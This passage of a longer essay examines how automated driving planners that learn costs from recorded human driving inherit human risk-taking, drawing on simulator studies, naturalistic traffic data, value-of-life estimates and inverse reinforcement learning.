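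Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) got a more mixed result with smoother copies in *MAVERIC*. They trained a neural network to represent a person's driving as a point in a space of styles, then moved that point to make the style more aggressive or more cautious. This solved the problem of the fixed reference cars, because it defined each person's alternatives relative to her own driving. Conventional controllers steered and kept a safe following distance.

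In a moving simulator, 24 people drove on a two-lane highway in light traffic and then rode with a copy of their own driving style and three variations of it. More than a quarter preferred the cautious variation to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one, so a single "more defensive than the user" setting would apparently have disappointed a fair number of them. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive car more than the copy, while more conscientious people tended to favor the cautious car. Schrum and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and with so few participants and so many correlations tested, the links with personality could easily be due to chance.

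Questionnaires can reach more people, but they depend on people's descriptions of their own driving. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) describes a study by Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian of Florida Atlantic University, who asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to handle the same situations. The 46 questions covered speed, following distance, lane changes, acceleration and overtaking. Most wanted the car to drive as they do, but less aggressively. Men reported driving more aggressively than women did, and expected a slightly more aggressive car.

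This doesn't quite agree with the findings of Basu and colleagues, whose students wanted the style they believed was their own. The people in Florida wanted a gentler style than the one they described as their own. Trust may explain part of the difference. Among Florida respondents who at least somewhat trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, the style they described as their own did not differ significantly from the style they wanted from the car. The Florida respondents were also imagining a car, while the students had just been in a simulated one.

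### Drivers who want the car to go faster

Experiments in real cars have produced evidence on both sides. Schrum and colleagues cite an experiment by Ekman and colleagues in which a human driver posed as an automated system, and people trusted the defensive style more. They also cite Yusof and colleagues, who found that aggressive drivers preferred defensive automated driving even more strongly than other people did. But Haselberger and colleagues list four earlier studies in which people preferred their own style, two that suggest the opposite (one by Basu and colleagues), and two in which the answer depended on age.

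In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 people recruited at Porsche commuted for a week with a system that controlled the speed while they steered. It kept to the speed limit, slowed down for bends and followed the car ahead. The drivers overrode the system about once every 1.7 minutes over 4,334 km, and recorded the reason on a phone each time.

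With each driver weighted equally, just over half of the corrections reflected personal preference rather than a system limitation or error. On straight roads, about 85 percent of these preference corrections increased speed, usually to slightly above the legal limit. Drivers also sped up before reaching a higher limit and slowed down late for a lower one. They rarely corrected the following distance, although the researchers did not count changes to the system's gap setting.

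These drivers wanted more assertive driving than the system provided, but not necessarily more assertive than their own. For example, someone who normally drives 15 km/h over the limit might raise the system's speed to 5 km/h over it, which is faster than the system chose but still more defensive than her own driving. The drivers also kept their hands on the wheel and were responsible for the car, so their corrections are weak evidence of what they would want as passengers.

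Records of everyday driving show how people behave when a slower ride means a longer trip. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025) gives an idea of how much longer. Over one stretch of road in the same car, a brusque driver took 300 seconds and a more conservative one took 400. Participants in the simulator experiments had nowhere to be, so unlike commuters, they could ask for a gentle ride without worrying about the extra time. Survey respondents can similarly ask for safety without giving anything up.

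Paying passengers can also find a car too cautious. Deng et al. (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used driverless taxis in China. They labeled one category of the riders' remarks "slow speed due to over-cautiousness".

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used drivers' corrections to adapt the car's speed. They did not copy people's manual driving, partly because they considered the research on whether people prefer their own driving style inconclusive. When a driver overrode the system with the pedals, the software shifted the correction earlier to allow for reaction time, then averaged it with the original speed to allow for overreaction. If the system chose 70 km/h and the driver chose 80, the system would aim for about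 75 on the next drive.

Of the 43 people who tried both versions in a moving simulator, 40 preferred the adapted speeds to the standard ones. They also overrode the adapted version for 23 percent of the drive, compared with 55 percent for the standard version. All of them tried the standard version first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The standard version always kept to the speed limit, so the result doesn't show whether people would have liked a copy of their own driving even more.

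### Why a passenger may want more margin than a driver

The most obvious difference between a driver and a passenger is control. Basu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Horswill and McKenna, who found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. A driver who feels uneasy can slow down at once, while a passenger has to accept what the car does. This difference resembles Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks, except that here it applies to the same person on the same road.

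None of the simulator experiments described here compared an automated car with a human chauffeur who drove identically, so it is unclear how much of the wish for larger safety margins comes from being a passenger and how much from distrusting a machine. The difference matters for planners because distrust may fade with experience, but passengers will still not control the car. The Florida respondents who trusted the technology wanted a car that drove much as they did, which favors distrust as an explanation. Haselberger and colleagues also expect that people may become comfortable with more aggressive driving styles as their trust grows.

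A passenger also doesn't know what the car has noticed. Suppose the car is approaching a stationary queue at 108 km/h. It needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², and 75 metres at 6 m/s². If the passenger would have started braking at 150 metres but the car waits until 75, she sits through another two and a half seconds at full speed. The car may have detected the queue long before, but she can't tell whether it has.

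If this is what bothers passengers, they may want an early reaction more than a larger margin. In the lane-position experiment, oncoming trucks made people significantly less relaxed with every style except the passive one, which visibly moved aside. However, only 15 percent of participants clearly noticed differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming traffic. Telling passengers what the system is doing might also help. In the 2026 experiment by Schwager and colleagues, several participants preferred the adapted speeds but were more satisfied with the standard system overall, because the adaptive one didn't explain what it was doing.

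Expectations can change how the same ride feels. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes a participant who felt a repeated ride was more aggressive after the researchers hinted the car might behave differently. The participant was surprised to learn that the two rides were identical.

The third reason is physical comfort. A driver turning the wheel knows which way the car is about to push her, but a passenger looking at her phone doesn't. Haselberger and colleagues cite research in which people found the movements of an automated car more demanding than those of a car they drove themselves. Sideways acceleration in a bend equals the square of the speed divided by the radius, so slowing down slightly reduces it noticeably. In their own experiment, the passive style allowed at most 3.9 m/s² and the sporty style 5.7 m/s², so the passive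 car had to take a tight bend about 17 percent slower. A passenger who chose the passive style for comfort would also get the lower speed, even if she had no view about the risk.

### Gentle driving and crash rates

Suppose the woman on the motorway tries several automated cars and picks one that stays two seconds behind the car in front, twice her own gap, and that a fifth of all her crashes are into the car ahead. Even if the longer gap prevented all of these, she would have only 20 percent fewer crashes, a safety multiple of 1.25. To be five times as safe, the car would also have to prevent three quarters of her other crashes, including those at junctions and with pedestrians. We can't tell from her choice of gap whether she would insist on that.

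The experiments don't show which crash rate people would prefer, because nobody in them chose between crash rates. Basu and colleagues asked their students how safe each ride was, but the rides lasted only a few minutes. In that time, a car that crashes five times as often as another can feel just as safe, or safer if it brakes more gently.

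## What recorded human driving shows about accepted risk

Recordings of real traffic are better evidence of the risks people take than simulator studies, because drivers on real roads are often in a hurry and can be killed. Researchers record traffic with drones, roadside cameras and detectors in the road surface, or by putting cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars. The recordings can show whether a motorway driver who stays one second behind the car in front is following unusually closely.

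### Following distances, speeds and junctions

For the highD dataset, drones filmed German motorways near Cologne in sunny weather. In *Highway traffic data*, Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019) found the shortest time headway of each of 110,381 vehicles while it was in view. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the following vehicle's speed. Each vehicle was typically in view for 14 seconds.

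| Shortest headway while in view | Share of vehicles |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds or less | 66.5% |
| 1 second or less | 35.0% |
| 0.5 seconds or less | 7.9% |
| 0.25 seconds or less | 0.9% |

Germany recommends a headway (the time gap to the car ahead) of 1.8 seconds and fines drivers for less than 0.9, according to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The paper fitted a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to headways from 1,341 stretches of car-following in NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings. The curve has a median of about 1.5 seconds, with 17 percent of headways under one second and 73 percent under two. The paper used this curve in a reward function, which scored a headway of about 1.3 seconds highest because it was the most common among the human drivers.

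Other recordings show similar headways. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean headway of 1.42 seconds on American highways. In *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic*, almost one in four drivers stayed less than a second behind the vehicle ahead, and the most common headway in free-flowing traffic was 0.8 seconds. *Investigating speed-safety association* reports that only 20 percent of vehicles had a headway under two seconds, but that figure includes every vehicle that crossed the detectors, even those with no vehicle close ahead.

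An average headway may not be what any driver prefers. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) found that headways in slow traffic fit a bell curve plus a long tail of larger gaps. The tail grows much faster above a certain speed, which the paper interprets as growing caution. The average therefore combines the gap drivers usually keep with the extra room they sometimes leave.

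Speeding is also common. In a 2015 survey by NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, 68 percent of free-flowing traffic exceeded the limit on freeways, about 56 percent on arterial roads, and about 58 percent on the smaller roads that feed them. Between 16 and 19 percent was at least 10 mph over the limit. In Britain, the share of cars speeding in 2017 was 9 percent on single carriageways with the national limit of 60 mph, 48 percent on motorways, 52 percent on 30 mph roads, and 86 percent on 20 mph roads, according to *Speed Compliance Statistics*. British drivers seem to choose a speed that suits the road, and to obey the limit when it is higher than that speed.

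These surveys measured speeds where drivers faced few constraints. *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* excludes places near junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras from its definition of free flow. The figures are therefore better evidence of the speeds drivers choose than of average speeds on the whole network.

Junctions can reveal a driver's limits more precisely. Suppose a driver waiting to turn across traffic lets a four-second gap pass and takes a six-second one. Her threshold probably lies between the two, and she accepted a longer wait to avoid the shorter gap. A recording that contained only the gap she took would show only that six seconds was enough for her.

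Rolling stops are harder to interpret because the risk a driver accepts to save a few seconds depends on how far she can see along the crossing road. Time headway doesn't measure this risk because, as Kruber and colleagues point out, it fails for crossing traffic. They say the same of time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed.

### How unevenly crashes fall on drivers

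Crashes are too rare for a few hours of drone footage to show which drivers have them. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over more than 30 million miles, including over 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020) defines a near-crash as any situation in which someone has to swerve or brake rapidly to avoid a crash.

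Engström, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics*, calculated each driver's rate of crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles over three months. The 25.4 percent of drivers with the highest rates accounted for 80 percent of the sum of all drivers' rates.

Some of this concentration is luck. If 1,000 equally safe drivers could each expect 0.3 such events in three months, about 740 would have none, and the other 260 would account for all the events. To separate luck from lasting differences, Engström and colleagues followed 1,809 drivers for another three months. Of the drivers who were in the high-risk group at first, 40 percent were in it again, compared with 18 percent of those who had been low-risk.

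Drivers who were high-risk in the first period were 2.2 times as likely as the others to be high-risk in the next, so there are lasting differences between drivers. But more than half of the high-risk drivers in the second period had been low-risk in the first. A developer who removed one quarter's worst drivers from a training set would still keep many of the next quarter's crashes and near-crashes.

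The rate also depends on what counts as a crash. Nearly a third of crashes never reach the police, according to Research In Action's *SHRP2 Data Generate Unique “All Crash” Rate for Teen Drivers*. A National Academies report compared SHRP 2 with national police records and found that the SHRP 2 rate was slightly below the national one when it included only crashes known to have been reported, but well above it when it included every crash that looked serious enough to report. SHRP 2 also recruited more young and old drivers than their share of the population, so neither figure describes the average American. Anyone who calculates a safety multiple has to count the same kinds of crash for human drivers and automated vehicles.

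### Choice, habit or mistake

A short gap may reflect a deliberate choice to accept risk to save time, but it may also come from habit, misjudgment or inattention. Only the deliberate choice reveals a preference, and recorded positions and speeds look much the same in all four cases.

Sometimes another driver creates the gap by changing lanes. *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* measured how this affects the driver behind. At one site, where traffic averaged 94 km/h, the median headway for these drivers fell from 2.81 seconds to 1.17. Their response afterward is better evidence of their preference than the shortened gap, because they can slow down until they regain their original gap.

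How long a short gap lasts therefore helps show whether the driver accepted it. In the German recordings, 31 percent of vehicles had a headway below 0.9 seconds at some moment. 12.6 percent kept a headway that short for at least a second while averaging more than 30 km/h, and about 8.6 percent did so for more than five seconds. Drivers in this last group are the most likely to have wanted to drive that close, or at least not to have minded.

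There is some evidence that drivers deliberately accept more risk to save time. In an earlier American study with instrumented cars, NHTSA found that drivers took more risks in moderately dense traffic that slowed them down than on nearly empty roads. Drivers who accept risk to save time would do this when delayed, although frustration would produce the same pattern. Kruber and colleagues also found that vehicles with headways under 0.4 seconds tended to be accelerating, which suggests that many were about to save time by overtaking a slower vehicle.

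Following closely does not by itself save much time. The woman on the motorway travels at the speed of the car ahead whether she is one second behind it or two, so the shorter gap gets her home one second earlier. In the made-up example from the first section, her one-second gap caused a crash every 500,000 km, or a chance of about 1 in 17,000 on a 30 km drive home. If a two-second gap would remove that risk, and she kept the shorter one only to save time, she would be valuing the avoidance of a crash at less than 17,000 seconds, or under five hours. Few people would accept a crash to save that much time. She may have another reason, such as keeping other cars from cutting in, or she may never have weighed the risk.

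Experience would do little to correct a driver who follows too closely. Only five vehicles in the German recordings braked harder than 5 m/s², or one for every 9,000 km of driving. She can drive for months before having to brake hard enough to find out whether her gap is long enough, and each uneventful trip makes it seem safer.

Misjudgment also shows up in questionnaires. The high-risk drivers in SHRP 2 rated changing lanes suddenly to get ahead as less dangerous than the low-risk drivers did. They reported more deliberate violations, but also more slips, which are actions that didn't go as intended. The differences were small. In a random pair of one high-risk and one low-risk driver, the high-risk driver would be only 8 percentage points more likely to have the higher score for slips than the lower one, and 13 points for violations. The gap was larger, at 35 points, for how often they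 braked hard. Scores for violations and sensation seeking were only weakly correlated with crashes (0.1 or less) and somewhat more strongly with near-crashes (about 0.2).

A lapse in attention can turn a tolerable gap into a crash. Kruber and colleagues cite a test-track experiment in which 64 distracted drivers received a warning 2.1 seconds before they would have hit an obstacle at about 55 km/h. Only a quarter avoided it. A driver who glances at her phone while following one second behind another car may have chosen to do both, but she probably didn't consider the chance that the car ahead would brake at that moment.

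Impairment makes crash rates an even less reliable measure of drivers' preferences. In the first section's illustration, drunk drivers covered 2 percent of the distance but would be responsible for 43 percent of all crashes. A crash rate that includes them is a poor measure of the risk sober drivers accept, and also of what the drunk drivers want, since they would presumably rather not crash.

Police reports can't show how much of the risk people chose. According to NHTSA's *Speeding* (2025), 28 percent of fatal crashes in 2023 were speeding-related, compared with 13 percent of injury crashes and 9 percent of property-damage-only crashes. A crash counts as speeding-related if a driver was charged with speeding or an officer listed racing, exceeding the limit or driving too fast for the conditions as a contributing factor. Speeding is usually deliberate, but drivers may misjudge the danger.

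### The price of a life on a faster road

Driving faster saves time but raises the risk of death, so decisions about speed limits show more clearly how people trade one against the other. Economists express this trade as the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, without putting a price on any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $20 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $2 million.

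In 1987 the US Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and 40 states did so. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) reasoned in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* that these states must have valued the time saved more than the extra deaths. The time saved per extra death therefore sets an upper limit on the value the states placed on a life.

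People slow down when a road is dangerous, for example in bad weather, so comparing speeds with deaths would have misled the researchers. Speeds and deaths were almost uncorrelated in their data. They therefore used the change in the law, which raised speeds for a reason unrelated to the weather. They compared rural interstates in states that raised the limit, before and after the change, with rural interstates in states that kept the old limit. They also compared them with urban interstates and other rural main roads, where the law did not let states raise the limit.

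In the 21 states that raised the limit and had adequate data, average speeds rose by only about 2 mph, but the death rate rose by roughly 35 percent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. In terms of the simple cost function from the first section, the states accepted one death for every 7.5 million minutes saved.

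The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the states' figure is about $3 million today, between a fifth and a quarter of the department's. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because people pay more for safety as their incomes rise, and the department's figure accounts for this. Vox similarly compared the states' figure with the $7.4 million used by the Environmental Protection Agency and concluded that raising the limits was a large net loss to society.

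Whether the lower figure reveals a public preference depends on who made the choice. State legislators voted on the limits, and drivers chose their speeds within or above them. *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) assumes that legislators knew about the trade-off and that they acted for a driver and voter near the middle of the range of opinion. As evidence, it cites a widely circulated 1984 report that described the effects of higher limits, and the fact that none of the states reversed its decision.

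Both points are open to doubt. A legislator could read that higher limits lead to more deaths without expecting a 35 percent increase, and voters might not notice extra deaths spread over a whole state. A driver who speeds up also puts other people at risk, so even a well-informed driver's choice of speed can understate what safety is worth to everyone on the road.

Estimates for individual states are too imprecise to show whether the states' preferences differ. They range from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that chance alone could explain this spread. The weighted average was $1.14 million. Keeping only the three states with statistically significant results would have raised it to $2.31 million, and they argue that journals inflate published values of a statistical life by selecting significant results in the same way. The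 lower figure is therefore reasonable evidence that American road policy once accepted a death for much less than the official value, but weaker evidence that an informed driver would have agreed.

### Who drives in the recordings used for training

A developer who learns from recordings gets the habits of whoever was driving. Drone and roadside footage contains ordinary traffic, including people who are late, tired or on the phone, and recordings from customers' cars would contain much the same mixture. SHRP 2 recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025) points to its 34 million miles as a source from which vehicle developers could learn what normal driving looks like.

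Automated-vehicle companies also record their own vehicles. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the American company Waymo that mixes automated and manual driving. Some of its demonstrations therefore come from software, and a planner that copies those is imitating another planner instead of a human driver. The people who drive such vehicles manually are presumably paid to drive carefully, so the gaps they leave to other vehicles may reflect the company's instructions more than the risks they accept in their own driving.

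The recordings also capture everyone around the vehicle. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) measured the headways of cars setting off at green lights in another Waymo dataset and found 1,788 cases of one human driver following another, but only 169 of an automated vehicle following a human. A developer can therefore get demonstrations from ordinary motorists even from a company's recordings, though the cameras capture less of what those motorists could see.

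Developers then decide which driving to keep. Most of it is uneventful, and another hour of empty motorway adds little to a planner's training. Xu and colleagues tested their selection process on 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving. Software searched for situations such as roadworks, debris, cyclists and cars cutting in, and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept 30 percent of that, or about 0.03 percent of the original distance. The published dataset has 4,021 segments chosen this way.

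Other recent datasets are similarly selective. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios from two years of recording, including bad weather, road closures, overtaking and accident scenes. Selecting scenarios this way overrepresents rare situations, which is useful for training a planner but means the data can't show how often a driver meets an emergency. That frequency is one of the two quantities the simple crash model in the first section needs.

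The selected recordings still contain few crashes, because crashes are rare even in ordinary driving. SHRP 2 recorded roughly one crash every 24,000 km, counting minor ones such as a tyre hitting a kerb. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one every 480 hours. The 1,000 nine-second scenarios total two and a half hours, and a random sample of ordinary driving of that length would have about a 1 in 190 chance of including a crash.

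Developers also have little reason to train a planner to imitate crashes. *UniUGP* (2025) adds separate collections of accident and hazard videos because standard benchmarks neglect such events, and uses them partly to train a model to predict accidents and identify who is involved. Xu and colleagues had experts score three possible trajectories from 0 to 10 at critical moments, and made sure that at least one scored above 6. Waymo released these scores for testing planners. They reflect what experts consider good driving, which may differ from what the recorded driver did.

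Engström and colleagues describe larger collections of crashes held by Lytx and SmartDrive, two companies that monitor commercial fleets and together record tens of thousands of crashes a year. Their systems save only 10 to 20 seconds of video around an event, and the companies own the data.

Recordings without crashes show what drivers gain from taking risks, but hardly ever the harm that can result. If a training set includes a driver who follows one second behind the car ahead on a motorway, she will almost certainly finish every recorded trip safely, so her gap will look as harmless as a two-second gap.

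## How a cost learned from demonstrations inherits human risk-taking

The recordings of the woman on the motorway contain no crash, but they show hundreds of moments when she could have dropped back and didn't. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights in a cost function from choices like these, whereas a planner takes the weights as given and searches for a trajectory. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested freeway, where recordings of earlier drivers on the ramp could be used to learn a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed.

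### Fitting weights to recorded choices

Many researchers who learn driving costs use a version of the method called maximum entropy. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to drivers on an American highway. For each moment in a recording, their software generated about 30 trajectories the driver could have taken. It then measured the features of each one, such as speed, strength of braking and closeness to the vehicle ahead. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, or w·f for short. The method assumes that drivers usually take a cheap trajectory but sometimes take a more expensive one:

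probability of a trajectory = exp(−w·f) / (sum of exp(−w·f) over all candidates)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. A trajectory that costs one unit more than another is therefore 2.72 times less probable. (Huang and colleagues work with rewards, so their formula has no minus sign.)

A made-up example shows how a gap becomes a weight. Huang and colleagues measure closeness as exp(−time headway), which is 0.368 at one second and 0.135 at two. Suppose a driver can either stay one second behind the car in front or drop back to two, which gets her home a second later, and that each lost second has a cost of 1. With w as the weight on closeness, the two costs are:

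cost of staying close = 0.368 × w

cost of dropping back = 0.135 × w + 1

The formula fits with w at about 0.66 if drivers stay close in 70 percent of the recorded moments, and at 7.9 if they stay close in only 30 percent. The second group's weight on closeness is twelve times as large, though the two groups differ only in the gap they choose.

With more features and candidates, there is no such shortcut, so a computer adjusts the weights step by step to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one recorded trajectory with features f*, the logarithm of its probability is −w·f* − log(sum of exp(−w·f)). Its slope with respect to any one weight is:

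slope = (average of that feature in the model) − (value of that feature in the recording)

The model's average counts each candidate in proportion to its probability. If the model follows more closely than the recorded drivers did, the slope is positive. The computer then raises the weight on closeness, which makes the close trajectories less probable. It stops when the slopes sum to zero over all recordings, which is when the model's average features equal the recorded drivers'. In the example with 70 percent close following, average closeness is 0.298 in both the recordings and the fitted model. Many other sets of probabilities would match the same averages. This one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds as little information as possible beyond those averages.

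The calculation never asks whether the recorded gaps were safe. It finds whatever weight on closeness reproduces them, at least on average. (The match is slightly off in practice, because researchers usually penalize large weights to keep the model from fitting quirks in the data.)

Huang and colleagues learned separate weights for each of 100 drivers, using 35 five-second stretches of driving per person to learn the weights and another 15 to test them. Closeness to other vehicles mattered to most drivers, while the importance of speed and comfort varied. The researchers measured how far the best of the three most probable candidate trajectories ended from the driver's real position. The average error was 2.1 metres with personal weights, 2.7 with weights shared by all drivers, and 4.5 with a standard traffic model. This test measures similarity to the driver, so a model of someone who tailgates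 can score well by reproducing the tailgating.

A developer can also skip the cost function and train a neural network to copy the driver's action in each situation. The main weakness of this direct imitation, according to *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022), is that errors compound. A small error takes the car into a situation slightly outside its training data, where it makes a larger error. A planner with a learned cost can recover more easily, because it compares new candidate trajectories from the car's current position.

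Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested direct imitation and learned costs in 7,051 simulated scenes in *TreeIRL*. A motion-prediction model trained by imitation caused collisions in 5 percent of the scenes, compared with 1 percent for each planner with a learned cost. Direct imitation reproduces the gaps human drivers leave, as a learned cost does, but it gives the developer no weight to inspect or change.

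### Risk that the driver underestimates

The formula assumes the driver knows the value of every feature. Suppose she thinks a collision is as bad as losing 1.5 million minutes, or almost three years. She is waiting at the junction from the first section, where pulling out saves one minute and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. By her own standards, that risk is as bad as losing 1.5 minutes, so she should wait. But she perceives only half the risk, so it feels as bad as losing 0.75 minutes, and she pulls out.

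An engineer who knows the true risk records many such choices. The driver pulls out whenever doing so saves more than 0.75 minutes for each one-in-a-million chance of a collision, so the fitted weight is 750,000 minutes per collision. A planner with this weight pulls out in the same situations, even if it estimates the risk perfectly. It repeats her mistake because the weight was fitted to choices she made while misjudging the risk.

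Suppose a driver would endorse giving risk a weight of w, but perceives only a fraction b of the true risk r. Her choices then reflect a risk cost of w × (b × r). A learner that assumes she perceives the true risk will explain the same choices as (b × w) × r, so it will infer a weight of b × w instead of w. If b = 0.5, a planner using the learned cost gives risk half the weight she would endorse.

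More recordings would give a more precise estimate of the product of b and w, but they can't separate the two, because only the product affects her driving. A driver who perceives all the risk and weights a collision at 750,000 minutes makes the same choices as one who perceives a quarter of the risk and weights a collision at 3 million.

The fraction of the risk she perceives may also vary between situations. If she perceives the full risk near pedestrians but half of it behind another car, the recordings will yield two different collision weights, even if she thinks the crashes matter equally. The weights could also differ because she really believes some crashes matter less. The error could be very large for following distance. As calculated in the previous section, if she kept her one-second gap only to save time, she would be valuing the avoidance of a crash at under five hours. A cost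 learned on the assumption that she knew the risk would include that figure.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behavior into what a person wants and the decision procedure that turns those wants into actions. For any behavior and any set of wants, some decision procedure would produce that behavior from those wants. The motorway driver might want to arrive and avoid crashing, and be fairly good at both. Or she might want to crash and never arrive, but reliably do the opposite of what would achieve it. She would drive the same way in either case. Further observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation.

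Scientists often choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. The woman who perversely wants to crash takes about as long to describe as the ordinary one, since the description only has to reverse her wants and her decision procedure. An explanation in which she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does is even shorter. These arguments are partly informal because the lengths depend on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers wants from behavior has to add what they call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply.

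An engineer might reply that the method can make some assumptions. If we assume that drivers want to arrive and would rather not crash, we rule out the perverse driver. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that this is the right kind of step. They also cite work in which Evans and colleagues assume that people may have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer those biases together with people's preferences.

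But common sense is less help with b, because a driver could plausibly perceive half the risk, or perceive all of it but care half as much. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as measuring what drivers believe about the danger, or informing them of it and checking whether they lengthen their gaps. The engineer would still have to assume that a driver's informed choice is the one that matters. The standard maximum-entropy method instead assumes that drivers' mistakes are random, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes in one direction produce misleading results.

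### Chosen risk and lapses

Random mistakes are less of a problem, because a planner doesn't have to repeat them. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) represents the level of randomness as a factor that multiplies the whole reward. Changing that factor makes drivers more or less erratic without changing which trajectory is best. The planners of Phan-Minh and colleagues and of Tomov and colleagues always execute the best-scoring candidate.

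Suppose the recorded drivers brake promptly 98 times in 100 when the car ahead brakes, and late the other two times. The fitted cost will be lower for prompt braking, so the planner will always choose it. The planner will keep the gap the drivers chose but won't repeat the late braking that turns a short gap into a crash. If the software also detects braking reliably, the result is the car from the first section that followed at one second yet crashed one-twentieth as often as the driver. A planner can therefore use exactly the same weights as its demonstrators and still be much safer than they are.

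Always choosing the best-scoring option can also make the planner follow more closely, on average, than the people it learned from. In the earlier example, 70 percent of the recorded drivers stayed one second behind and 30 percent dropped back. The fitted model reproduces this mixture, but the planner stays one second behind every time. If the demonstrations instead come from two equal groups, one staying close 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, the fitted weight is 4.3, which describes neither group and gives the two gaps equal scores. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that the learned reward is essentially an average over the demonstrations.

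Some lapses are also not random. A driver looking at her phone may drift closer to the car in front but is unlikely to leave extra room by accident. Suppose drivers follow closely 30 percent of the time when attentive, but are inattentive a fifth of the time and then always end up one second behind the car in front. Close following then makes up 44 percent of the recorded moments, and the fitted weight falls from 7.9 to 5.3. A planner with this lower weight still drops back when doing so delays the car by one second. When the delay is 1.5 seconds, it stays close, whereas a planner with the attentive drivers' weight would drop back. The planner does not reproduce the lapses, but it gives distance less weight because of them.

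Planners that learn from the same recordings can also copy different aspects of human driving, depending on the features in the cost. A cost on time headway makes the planner keep human gaps even if it reacts faster than people do. A cost on the probability of a collision makes it accept about as much risk as the drivers did. If it reacts faster than they did, a one-second gap is less risky for it than it was for them, so it may follow even more closely and lose some of its safety advantage.

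### A collision weight without collisions

Training recordings contain almost no crashes, so they provide little direct evidence for the weight on collisions. If the recordings contain no collisions and some of the candidates do, the slope for the collision weight is positive however large the weight already is. Training keeps raising the weight until it reaches its step limit or the penalty on large weights stops the increase. The final weight therefore depends partly on the step limit and the strength of the penalty.

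Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the collision weight at 10, because this fitted the recorded driving better than learning the weight. A weight of 10 makes a candidate with the maximum collision score about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise identical one without a collision, while a weight of 20 would make it almost 500 million times less probable. Each person's recordings contain 35 stretches of driving and no crashes, so they provide very little evidence for choosing between the two weights.

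When the chance of a collision is one in a million, the weight placed on collisions matters a great deal. A weight of 10 adds a cost of 0.00001, which the planner will effectively ignore, but a weight of 10 million adds a cost of 10. Recordings of human driving could help set the weight, since drivers accept small risks all the time. But researchers would need to know the probability of a collision on each candidate trajectory, which is hard to estimate because crashes are so rare.

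If a model's risk estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor, the fitted weight cancels the error as long as the planner uses the same model. For example, if the model overstates every risk tenfold, the fitted weight is ten times too small. If the developer later corrects the model but keeps the old weight, the planner becomes ten times too tolerant of risk.

Planners often leave small probabilities out altogether. The planner built by Tomov and colleagues starts with a search whose cost function has a hand-set collision weight. The search predicts a single, most probable future for the other vehicles and penalizes a collision only if it occurs in that future. It also penalizes coming within two metres of the vehicle ahead. Apart from that penalty, how the planner treats unlikely collisions must depend on its learned preference for human-like driving, even though a designer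 chose the collision weight.

### From a simulated highway to Las Vegas

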